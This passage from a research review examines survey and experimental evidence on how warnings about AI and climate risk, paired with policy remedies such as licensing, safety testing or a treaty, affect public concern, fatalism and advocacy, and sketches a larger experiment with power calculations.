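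Afterwards, people considered seven individual actions, such as driving less, and five collective ones, such as volunteering or donating. For each, they said whether they intended to do it more or less often, and how much they thought it would help if many people did it. They also said how willing they were to share news articles and petitions about the climate.

Five interventions dealt mainly with response efficacy:

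- Two gave estimates of how much various actions reduce emissions, either as a quiz or as plain statements.
- Two gave people information about carbon footprints, either their own or an average American's.
- One asked people to list ways in which they would benefit personally from acting, such as better health or lower bills.

All five made people think the actions would have more impact, but only the list of personal benefits made them intend to act more. The two lessons on emissions and the two on carbon footprints did not, even though they substantially raised the belief they were meant to.

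The exercise that raised intentions most asked people to imagine themselves living through a bad but preventable future caused by climate change. They became more afraid, more angry and more aware of the risk, and intended to do more, but did not think that the actions would have more impact. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient to motivate people. The result is hard to reconcile with Witte's model, in which fear can lead to denial if people's sense of efficacy does not rise with it. However, everyone in the sample believed in climate change, and many probably already knew what they could do about it.

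Social relevance worked better than response efficacy for spreading information. In one intervention, people read climate headlines and wrote short comments on why each mattered to people they knew. Their willingness to share articles on social media was 16% higher than the control group's, and they were also more willing to share petitions they had not commented on. The emissions quiz had only a small effect on sharing. But writing comments did not make people intend to take more action themselves, so persuading people to share a petition and persuading them to volunteer may require different messages.

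People who wrote a letter to a child or teenager they knew, to be read in 2050 when the recipient would be an adult, thought the actions had more impact, planned to do more and were more willing to share. Writing the letter also made them feel angrier, more hopeful and more determined. Because so many things changed at once, it's hard to say which of them mattered.

The control group did nothing, so some of the gains may come from spending several minutes thinking about the climate, whatever the exercise. But that can't explain why the emissions quiz and the footprint survey, which also took effort, failed to raise intentions. The results also concern only intentions, not actions. Most importantly for AI, the quizzes were about the impact of things people can do themselves. A licensing law would ask less of people directly, but it depends on Congress. If people can learn that flying less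 is more effective than they thought and still not plan to fly less, evidence that such a law would work may not lead them to do much either.

### Explaining a policy and explaining activism

In *Behavioral interventions*, efficacy meant the effect of an action on emissions. For a political remedy, it matters more whether petitions, marches and letters can change what governments do. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy, and two of them make a useful comparison.

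One was a video that explained three policies: a ban on new combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax that funds equal cash transfers to American adults, and a green infrastructure programme. In earlier research, the same video had raised Americans' support for the carbon tax by 0.33 standard deviations, a large effect for a short message.

In the other intervention, which explained activism, people were told that 80% of Americans favour climate-friendly behaviour, although most assume that only 60% do, and that the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists, had helped to get climate policies through Congress. They were also told that donations and marches work. Finally, they were asked to recall or imagine friendship and happiness from taking part.

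*A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, measured several kinds of advocacy and included a control group that watched a video on tying knots. The results below come from its supplement.

| | Public awareness | Political advocacy | Financial advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's score | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Change after the policy video | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
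| Change after the activism intervention | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The policy video had practically no effect on political advocacy (p = 0.63), although it had earlier increased support for a policy in a different sample. Because the samples differed, the results don't prove that the video changed opinions without changing behaviour in the same people. They do show why we can't assume that more support for a remedy means more action.

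The activism intervention looks much better, but it was long, and people could quit partway through. If the less committed ones quit, those who remained would have scored higher even without the intervention. The supplement therefore reports Lee bounds, which show how small or large the effect could be under extreme assumptions about who dropped out. The bounds for the activism intervention run from −0.05 to +0.12 for political advocacy, from +0.01 to +0.15 for public awareness, and from +0.01 to +0.16 for financial advocacy. The evidence for a gain is therefore stronger for the last two. The policy video's effect on political advocacy stays between −0.01 and +0.01.

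The activism intervention also combined evidence that activism works with the promise that it feels good. Goldwert and Vlasceanu report a follow-up with 1,986 Americans that tested the two separately. One group got only the evidence, another got only the message about emotional benefits, and two groups got both, one with a writing task and one without. A control group again learned to tie knots. The table shows how people's intentions to attend a climate march and to move their money out of banks that finance fossil fuels differed from the control group's. Some figures come from comparisons between the other groups.

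| | Attend a march | Leave the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that activism works | +0.020 | +0.043* |
| Emotional benefits | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Both | +0.085* | +0.077* |
| Both, with a writing task | +0.073* | +0.070* |

*Significantly different from the control group.

Evidence alone made people more willing to leave their bank, but not to march. Evidence combined with the emotional benefits raised intention to march from about 0.36 to 0.44, and the share willing to post a climate video from roughly 31% to 45%.

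The first three rows and the control group form a 2×2 design like the one in the first section. For the march, the separate effects add up to 0.036, while the combination had an effect of 0.085, a difference of 0.049. That interaction is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in seven. For leaving the bank, the separate effects add up to 0.065, close to the 0.077 for both together. The safest reading is that each part helped a little and that people responded more when they got both.

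The researchers measured personal and collective efficacy in the follow-up, but the supplement gives no results for either. The evidence may have worked by convincing people that activism is effective, or in another way, such as by showing them that most other Americans agreed with them.

### Frames that make AI seem controllable

The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, has come close to testing whether a remedy changes fatalistic beliefs about AI. Its advice to campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), says that distinguishing AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear".

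The evidence comes from a larger project, the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). In interviews and focus groups, some people first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to describe AI as a technology that humans can control.

However, a person can stop fearing a takeover for two reasons. She may decide that people can prevent it, which would make her less fatalistic, or that it was never possible, which lowers perceived threat. The participants seem to have done some of both. FrameWorks was content with either, because it wanted to move the discussion away from what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns" and towards bias against marginalised groups. But the second reason defeats the purpose of warning about catastrophe. Some catastrophic risks also don't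 depend on AI being conscious, such as a system helping a terrorist make a virus.

The project's survey experiments were much larger. FrameWorks Institute describes three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults in total. None of the questions in its methods supplement measured fatalism as such, but some measured how confident people were that the government, companies or "we, as a society" would reduce bias in AI.

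These questions combine beliefs that Hart and Feldman treated separately. The government scale, for example, measures both optimism that the government will pass laws and confidence that it can create effective policies. Someone who thinks the government can create effective policies but doubts it will pass them would score in the middle, as would someone who is unsure about both. No question measures whether respondents think their own effort would make a difference.

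The messages in the second wave, which had 2,931 participants, are the most interesting. One was a critique. It said that companies put profit first, that there are very few rules on AI, and that the resulting harm falls mostly on Black, Brown and low-income communities. It called for action but did not say what to do. Another message described a better future in which companies disclose where they get their data and must meet regulations that prevent such harm. A third contained the critique followed by the better future. With a control group that read nothing, this gives all four cells of the 2×2 design:

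| | No solution | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | Control group | Better future |
| **Critique** | Critique | Critique and better future |

FrameWorks asked about support for policies, such as mandatory yearly checks for bias, and evidently kept the first wave's questions on collective efficacy. It could therefore compare how a warning alone and the same warning with a solution affected both outcomes. But its published results cover how well people understood bias in AI and the role of humans in it, not policy support or efficacy.

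There may be an innocent reason for this. The supplement presents only data that support FrameWorks' recommendations, and FrameWorks recommends neither the critique nor the better future. The effects may also have been too small to detect, which anyone who obtained the data could check. With 12 messages and a control group, each arm had about 225 people, so an interaction would have needed to be roughly 0.26 standard deviations to be significant.

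Even a clear result would have limits. The harm in these messages was discrimination, which many people have seen or experienced, and the solution described accountability in general terms without proposing a particular bill. The combined message was also about twice as long as either of its parts.

### Which dangers make people sign

Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the research organisation Social Change Lab, says that campaigners have failed to turn widespread concern about AI into participation. The lab planned experiments with eight conditions that would vary the harm, from job losses to AI warfare and extinction, and measure actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. These actions are more demanding than intending to read and talk about AI risk, an intention that rose slightly after two of Roniger's articles.

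The resulting trial, in March 2026, had 3,467 British participants. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports some of the scores on its index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental damage came first and extinction last. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

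The top harm scores exactly 100, which suggests that the index shows how each harm did relative to the others. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the gap between 100 and 14 could reflect a large or small difference in behaviour. If Social Change Lab kept to eight conditions, each had about 430 people. At that size, and with a quarter of people signing, the signature rates in two conditions would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

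Extinction came last in both this ranking and the one from Trippenbach and colleagues. But jobs, which Americans picked as the theme most likely to make them act, scored only 58 in Britain. The studies differ in country, messages and method, so this doesn't prove that people misjudge what would make them act, but it adds to the doubts about asking them.

The trial varied the harm but let everyone sign the same petition, so in a sense every participant got a warning followed by a remedy. The results can show which warnings work best with a petition for regulation, but not whether people would have been more or less alarmed or fatalistic without one. They also cannot show whether the extinction warning did badly because people found extinction implausible or because they thought a petition could do nothing about it.

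That second explanation is plausible. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the harms that move people to act tend to be specific, local, immediate and "fightable". Its example is a small town in Pennsylvania, where a petition against a data centre gathered more than 1,800 signatures and the project was dropped. The largest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people, though this is not a fair comparison because signing a petition is far easier than travelling to a protest. The townspeople also had reason to hold all three beliefs. Refusing permission would certainly stop the data centre, local officials had the power to refuse, and a few hundred more signatures could plausibly affect their decision.

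A federal licence or an international treaty offers much less of this. A campaigner could try to supply it by naming the committee that will vote on a bill, the undecided members and the number of letters they have received. Such a message would address whether the policy will be adopted and whether a reader's own effort would help, as well as whether the policy works. It might make a warning about extinction more effective than another paragraph on the merits of licensing would.

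## Whether it matters which remedy is named

A reader may believe that a town can block a data centre but doubt that a treaty can restrain China. If so, the same warning could work well when paired with one remedy and fail when paired with another. Three differences between remedies seem most likely to matter.

The effect of naming a remedy may depend on how specifically the message describes it. "Stronger rules" leaves readers to imagine the rules, whereas "no company may release a model that fails a federal safety test" tells them how the policy would work. That may make the policy easier to believe in, though every detail also gives readers something to object to. Conservatives in the Engagious dial tests preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

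Remedies also differ in how much they restrict. A drastic remedy may provoke more solution aversion or make the danger seem greater. Some remedies depend on other countries, whose governments American readers may distrust and can't vote out.

| Remedy | What it restricts | Dependence on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Little, unless officials can block a model that fails | Low |
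| Licensing | Release, or even development, without approval | Low for American companies |
| Compute limits | All training above a certain scale | High if foreign developers can exceed the limit |
| Pause or ban | All development of more advanced AI | High, for the same reason |
| Treaty | Whatever its members agree to restrict | Complete |

The most restrictive remedies also tend to depend most on other countries. If a message about a treaty did worse than one about testing, the reason could be either the treaty's restrictiveness or its dependence on other countries.

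### Standards, a ban or no rules

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between policies that differed in how much they restricted AI. The full questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes three approaches:

- **Standards.** Companies must put safety and security measures in place for their most advanced models, with guardrails against extreme risks. These include people using AI to make bioweapons and AI evading human control.
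- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until more research proves that they would be safe.
- **No regulation.** Users are responsible for anything illegal they do with AI, and the companies that make it face no new rules.

Voters saw these two at a time.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
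| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain any of these majorities. The margin doesn't cover other problems, such as possible differences between people who join online survey panels and other voters.

Most people preferred standards, the milder remedy, to a ban, and preferred a ban to nothing. But only the description of standards mentioned bioweapons and loss of control, so it also contained a short warning. The ban might have done better if its description had named the same dangers.

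The AI Policy Institute has a stake in the results. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for policies. The institute wrote the June questions itself but published them in full. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its earlier questions, and the results were similar.

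Its summary overstates Republican support for oversight. According to one chart's heading, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. In the full results, 61% of Republicans chose government-led safety standards over company-led ones, and 49% supported shared international standards.

The survey also shows how much the description of a single remedy can matter. In one question, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and 13% opposed it. In another, 59% supported having government experts test models for national security risks, and 23% opposed it. Both questions gave arguments for and against, but critics in the second one warned of government influence over private companies. Experiments that compare "testing" with "licensing" could therefore get different results depending on how they describe each.

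### Why support for a data centre ban fell

The most striking result in the survey concerns a ban on new data centres in the respondent's own community. The ban was worded the same way each time, but the alternative changed. In one question, companies could build data centres with no AI-specific rules. In another, they could build them with guardrails on the AI systems, which could include safety requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers.

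| Alternative to the ban | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points even if different people had answered the two questions. The fall was nearly the same among Democrats (19 points), Republicans (20) and independents (18).

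Mentioning standards may not have reassured people, even though their answers changed. A voter might most want data centres with guardrails, accept a ban as second best, and like unregulated data centres least. She would choose the ban in the first question and guardrails in the second, because only the second offers guardrails. She would be just as worried as before and think no less of the ban.

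Experiments that add a remedy to a warning ask everyone the same question afterwards, with the same options, but only some participants have read about the remedy. If the two groups answer differently, the remedy has probably changed what people think. In the data centre questions, by contrast, the options themselves changed, so answers could change without anyone changing their mind. The survey also didn't ask how dangerous people thought AI was after each question, so it provides no evidence of reassurance or solution aversion.

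The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters oppose only data centres without rules. That fits many of the answers, but 38% still wanted a ban when the alternative included guardrails. The poll also bundled the guardrails together, so some people may have liked the job protections more than the protection against extreme risks. Others may have chosen the option because it sounded like a compromise.

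The result suggests a risk for campaigners who want a drastic policy. If their message also mentions a milder one, some readers who would have accepted a ban may settle for standards. This effect is separate from whether the remedy makes people less worried.

### Changing one feature at a time

If people prefer an international agreement on AI safety to a national plan for AI innovation, it could be because they like safety or international cooperation. A conjoint experiment, the method that Kotcher and colleagues used for climate messages, can separate the two. A computer picks each feature of a proposal at random, so "safety" appears as often with "national" as with "international", and any other attractive feature is equally common in safety and innovation proposals. If people choose the safety proposals more often, it is because they prefer safety to innovation.

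Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to study preferences for AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Their proposals varied in whether the aim was to protect people from AI harms or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

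Each feature had two versions, which made eight possible proposals. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. That produced 256,302 evaluated proposals.

| Feature | Preferred version | Difference in how often people chose it | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safety | 12 points | Safety, by a wide margin |
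| Who develops the rules | Governments | About 3 points | Governments |
| Level | International | About 3 points | No clear preference |

A difference of 12 points means people chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose an international proposal over a national one about 53% of the time.

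The preference for international rules appeared in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, but people in China preferred national rules. Support for international rules was also stronger for warfare than for the workplace or policing. Warfare is the closest of the three to a catastrophic danger that crosses borders, so a warning about such a danger might make an international remedy more appealing.

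Lundgren and Tallberg also tested whether the features affected one another. People apparently valued safety about as much in international proposals as in others, since the difference was less than half a percentage point and not statistically significant.

But "international level" is a very abstract description of a treaty, with no mention of China, inspections or what would happen to a country that cheated. A preference for safety also doesn't imply a preference for strict rules, because a safety rule can require anything from a short report to a complete ban. The proposals also didn't concern superintelligence or human extinction.

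About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but inattention doesn't seem to explain the results, because the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed.

All participants read about the benefits and risks of AI before choosing, and all saw proposals for regulation, so the experiment can't show how a remedy affects perceived threat or fatalism. People who already thought AI was risky had a stronger preference for safety. A warning that raised perceived threat might strengthen that preference too, but people who see more risk in AI may also differ from others in many ways that could explain it.

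### Naming a regulator's powers

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) tested messages that were much closer to campaign speeches. Diffusion, the research organisation Stone directs, surveyed 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025. In an online dial test, participants heard five recorded messages in random order and rated their persuasiveness on a slider from 0 to 100, starting at 50. They had to move the slider at least once every two seconds. After each message, they also rated it overall.

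| Message | Remedy | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies must get consent and pay to use people's work | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | A regulator can test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | Workers and unions get a seat at the table | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Build safeguards now and keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach with clear, risk-based rules | 67.1 |

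The regulator message provides the best hint that specificity matters. It described the dangers of adding AI to the country's digital infrastructure, then proposed a regulator and listed its powers. Stone divides the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in every group between 30 and 42 seconds into the message, as it reached this proposal. The gap between the most and least persuaded groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. If the proposal had provoked solution aversion among some listeners, the gap should have widened.

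However, the details may not have caused the rise. Listeners tend to move a slider down when they hear something unpleasant and up when it is pleasant. Stone interprets a dip during the workers message this way, as disapproval of companies replacing British workers rather than of the message. The rise during the regulator message could likewise reflect relief that the frightening part was over, and a vague promise of "strong safeguards" might also have produced it.

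The long-term message is the closest of the five to a warning about AI catastrophe, and its remedy was among the vaguest. It had the lowest slider ratings, rising from 53.9 after ten seconds to only 66.1 by the end. Some people in Stone's focus groups thought the danger far-fetched, and one said you could "just turn it off". The message may therefore have rated poorly because of the danger it described, the remedy it proposed, or both.

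Stone concludes that the most persuasive messages name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. This is plausible, but five messages are too few to separate the effects of these elements from one another or from the popularity of the causes. Every message also included some remedy, so there was no threat-only message to compare them with.

A specific institution may also be less popular than the job it does. Independent regulators had a net favourability of +26 in the survey, compared with −8 for the AI Security Institute, the government body that the regulator message proposed to strengthen. Stone attributes this partly to people knowing little about the institute. An American message that proposed that the Department of Energy test AI models might have the same problem, even if readers liked the idea of testing.

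### Remedies without an experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people a warning about AI and varied whether it proposed licensing, compute limits, pre-release testing, a pause or a treaty. Roniger, the FrameWorks Institute, and Battiston and colleagues each tested messages that offered a solution, but none compared one remedy with another.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment with messages about an AI arms race, a danger that a treaty might address. It concludes that communicating this danger requires explaining the policy trade-offs, but this is advice about the warning, not a test of a treaty as the remedy.

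Researchers have more often measured support for these remedies as an outcome, as Roniger did with an agency and a pause. Her split results suggest that the best warning may depend on which policy a campaigner wants, but they don't show the effect of naming that policy in the warning.

Polls give some idea of how much resistance to expect for some remedies. The closest item to licensing in the June survey was a formal review of advanced models before release, compared in the question to the review of new drugs. Voters preferred it to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. The questionnaire did not cover compute limits, which may be especially hard to put in a short message. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is very precise, but most readers would not know what it would prevent. A campaigner would first have to explain why the amount of calculation matters, and that explanation could have its own effect.

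### If China ignores the treaty

The most common objection to an AI treaty is that China would ignore it. Someone who raises this objection may want the treaty but doubt that it would work, which would be a case of low response efficacy rather than solution aversion.

In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal.

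Yet many people support international rules. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55% favoured working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% were against, even though the question included the argument that "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 29% would have supported shared standards while distrusting China to comply (55 + 74 − 100). The true overlap could differ, since the polls used different samples and the shared standards might not include China.

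International standards were still 16 points less popular than the bill on pre-release testing. The reference to China may be part of the reason, but opponents in the question also warned of foreign influence over American companies, which is closer to disliking the remedy than doubting that it would work. Since everyone read both arguments, the poll can't show how much either one reduced support.

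Results in other polls vary with the question. A Fox News poll (May 2026) found registered voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI rules with other countries and acting alone, with about 6 in 10 Democrats for coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans against. But *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland, 2025) found that majorities in both parties favoured a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty against a particular weapon may be easier to support than "coordination", even though it is more restrictive.

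Worry about China doesn't always turn people against international bodies, either. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would most trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, but more than half of those who chose one of the listed options picked a multinational or public-private partnership. People more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to pick the American government or private firms, but they were not significantly less likely to pick a multinational partnership.

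The same objection applies to national rules, because a country that restrains its own companies may fall behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if that happened. Stone's British survey included a small experiment on how competition with other countries affects support. People rated the importance of strong national laws on AI, and a random third of them saw the words "before China does" added to the question. Stone reports that this wording gained only 2 points nationally, while wording about not relying on American technology gained 10. The China wording seemed to put off some of his six groups, but the smallest group had only about 100 people per version, so shifts within it could easily be chance.

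The objection that China would cheat on a treaty could be used to test response efficacy. If people reject a treaty for this reason, evidence that cheating would be difficult should make them more supportive and less fatalistic. A message that repeated how much the world needs a treaty would not address their doubt. Evidence about cheating should do little for people who object to foreign influence over American companies.

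*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests what such evidence might look like. It examines how the United States and China could check on each other without relying on either to tell the truth. One example goal is to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years. That is a more convincing reply to a sceptic than a promise of "strict verification".

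Mentioning inspections would not answer every doubt. The proposals concern how to detect violations, not how to punish them, so a reader might accept that inspectors would catch China violating a treaty and still expect no punishment. She might also doubt that China would sign. Hart and Feldman's story about effective climate policies barely raised people's belief that those policies would work, so a sentence or two about inspections may not be enough.

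## How to design a test that separates the three views

To separate the three views, researchers would have to give people the same warning with and without a remedy, and the same remedy with and without a warning. They could do this by randomly assigning each participant to read a warning about AI or an unrelated text, and then one of several second halves:

| Second half of the message | After an unrelated text | After a warning |
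|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Control | Threat-only |
| Licensing, safety testing, compute limits or a treaty | Remedy alone (four arms) | Paired (four arms) |
| Progress on AI safety, with no policy | – | Progress |

The test includes a progress arm because several earlier studies mixed good news with solutions. If news of progress makes people less worried but a proposed law does not, the reassurance comes from thinking that the danger is already shrinking.

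### Writing the messages

Each half of the message should be about the same length in every arm. If the threat-only message stopped after the warning, its readers would spend less time thinking about AI than readers of a paired message. Filling the second half with more warnings would give them twice as much warning. A neutral paragraph, for example on how factories make computer chips, avoids both problems.

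Tone is harder to match, because a solution naturally sounds more hopeful than a warning. The paragraphs about the solution should be as sober as the warning and make clear that nobody has adopted the policy yet. Before the experiment, a separate group could rate every paragraph for hopefulness, clarity and credibility, so that the researchers can rewrite any that stand out.

Researchers should also test several texts for each remedy. If one description of licensing typically does 0.1 standard deviations (SD) better or worse than another because of its wording, using a single text could introduce an error as large as the effect they hope to find. Averaging over six texts would cut that error to 0.1 ÷ √6, or about 0.04 SD. The warnings should vary too, but each one should appear both alone and with every remedy, so that a strong or weak warning affects all those arms equally.

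### What to ask, and when

About two weeks before the experiment, participants would answer a survey on a range of political subjects, including the four remedies and the dangers of AI. The survey would identify people who oppose licensing before any message can change their minds, which a test of solution aversion requires.

After the message, questions about perceived threat have to come first, followed by questions about fatalism, response efficacy and support. Otherwise, readers who saw only the threat would learn about licensing from a question before they rate the threat.

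The test should measure perceived threat with two questions. One can be adapted from the Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The other would ask about the risk all things considered. In an earlier example, hearing of a law that might pass lowered a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 9%. Her answer to the "unimpeded" question should stay at 10%, since that question rules out the law. If a reader lowers that answer too, she has started to doubt the danger itself.

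The last measure is a real action, because people exaggerate what they have done. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, checked voting records and identified 28% of participants as having said they voted when they had not. Goldwert and Vlasceanu avoided this problem in their climate study by inviting people to write to their representatives and then delivering the letters. An AI experiment could do the same, with an identical invitation in every arm. It should let people write about AI in their own words, because a ready-made letter about licensing would favour those who had just read about licensing.

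### What each view predicts

The table compares a warning paired with a policy solution to the same warning alone. It divides the second view into reassurance and solution aversion because they produce different results.

| | Perceived threat | Response efficacy | Fatalism | Support | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The remedy helps** | Same or higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | More |
| **The remedy reassures** | Lower all things considered, same if "unimpeded" | Higher | Lower | Same or lower | Fewer |
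| **The remedy provokes aversion** | Lower on both questions, among its opponents | Same or lower among its opponents | No clear prediction | Lower among its opponents | Fewer from its opponents |
| **The remedy changes little** | Same | Same or slightly higher | Same | Same | Same |

Measures of response efficacy and fatalism can't show whether a remedy moves people to act or reassures them into doing nothing, because in both cases people believe that it would work. Letters to Congress can separate the two cases. Someone who feels less fatalistic and writes a letter has reacted as Witte's model predicts, while someone who feels less fatalistic and does nothing may have decided that others will take care of the problem.

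Researchers can also use the arms with a remedy but no warning to test whether the remedy's effect depends on the warning. If Witte is right, there should be a positive interaction, meaning the remedy adds more after a warning than it does alone. If people simply like licensing, it should add about the same in both cases.

Finding no difference would support the third view only if the remedy texts had made people think the policies would work. The researchers should also ask participants how high a priority AI regulation is, since support for it may already be too high to rise much.

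Each view could be right about a different policy, so the experiment needs four remedies. For example, safety testing might win support from nearly everyone, while a treaty might make its opponents doubt the danger.

### How many people it takes

The sample has to be large enough to detect effects of the size that messages usually have. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, those changes equal 0.04 to 0.16 SD, so 0.1 SD is a reasonable effect size for the test to target.

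Chance makes each arm's average a little too high or too low. With *n* people in each arm, this error is typically 1/√*n* SD, or 0.1 SD with 100 people and 0.05 SD with 400. The difference between two arms includes both errors, which combine to √(2/*n*) SD.

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times this combined error. But if the true effect were exactly that large, bad luck would push the result below the line half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true effect has to be another 0.84 errors higher, or 2.8 in total. So the smallest effect *d* that two arms can reliably detect is

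*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to *n* = 15.7/*d*²

An interaction involves four averages, so its error is √(4/*n*) and each arm needs twice as many people.

| Effect to detect | People per arm, comparing two arms | People per arm, for a 2×2 interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 SD | 300 | 590 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 785 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Each arm of Roniger's study had about 300 people, about a fifth of the number needed to detect a difference of 0.1 SD.

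Putting 3,140 people in each of the ten crossed arms would take 31,400 people, close to the 31,324 in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's study. A smaller version could test the average interaction across the four remedies with about 18,300 people: about 1,570 in each arm with a remedy, 2,100 each in the control and threat-only arms, and 1,570 in the progress arm. That is enough to detect an average interaction of 0.1 SD, and a difference of 0.1 SD between the warning alone and the warning with any one remedy.

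The earlier survey reduces the required sample, because researchers can subtract much of the variation that existed before anyone read a message. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is 0.7², or about half. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that questioning people repeatedly gave similar results to questioning them once, but with much greater precision.

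Recruiting half as many people would still be unwise, because letters to Congress have no baseline to subtract. If 1% of threat-only readers and 2% of all paired readers wrote a letter, the full sample would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Solution aversion is harder to detect because it concerns only the minority who oppose the remedy. If 21% of people oppose it, as in the Rethink Priorities poll about a federal agency, each paired arm would contain only about 330 opponents. The experiment could detect a drop of about 0.2 SD in the threat they perceive, but probably not a drop of 0.1 SD. The researchers could use the earlier survey to invite extra opponents.

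To support the third view, the experiment would have to rule out effects large enough to matter, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to do with their equivalence tests. With all four remedies combined, it would measure the remedy's effect to within about 0.05 SD, so an estimate near zero would rule out larger effects.

Comparing four remedies with the threat-only arm on five outcomes makes 20 comparisons, enough for about one to be significant by chance, so the researchers should publish their main comparisons in advance. The best main comparison would pool all the paired messages and compare them with the warning alone.

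### A pilot without a control group

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were his friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, an online service that pays study participants. They spent about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable", or easy to move.

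No group read an unrelated text, so we don't know how many people would have given the same answers anyway. The answer options were also skewed toward increased support. Three were for becoming slightly, moderately or much more supportive, one was for no change, and one was for becoming less supportive, so people choosing at random would have reported increased support 60% of the time.

Asking people whether their views have changed is a problem because a reader who has always wanted AI regulation can only say so by ticking "much more supportive". Psychologists call this response substitution, meaning that people answer the question they wish they had been asked.

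*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) compared such answers with the results of randomised experiments. In one case, people read about a Republican politician accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, few of whom would have voted for him anyway, but lowered Republicans' support for him by two points on a seven-point scale. Across ten pieces of information and both parties, answers to the direct question indicated the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 cases.

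Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their opinion now, and then what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. This method got the direction of the effect wrong in only 3 of the 20 cases. After a new COVID variant appeared, 39% of people said they were more concerned when SurveyMonkey asked them directly, compared with 17% under Graham and Coppock's method. But people can be wrong about what they would have thought, so random assignment with a control arm is still better.

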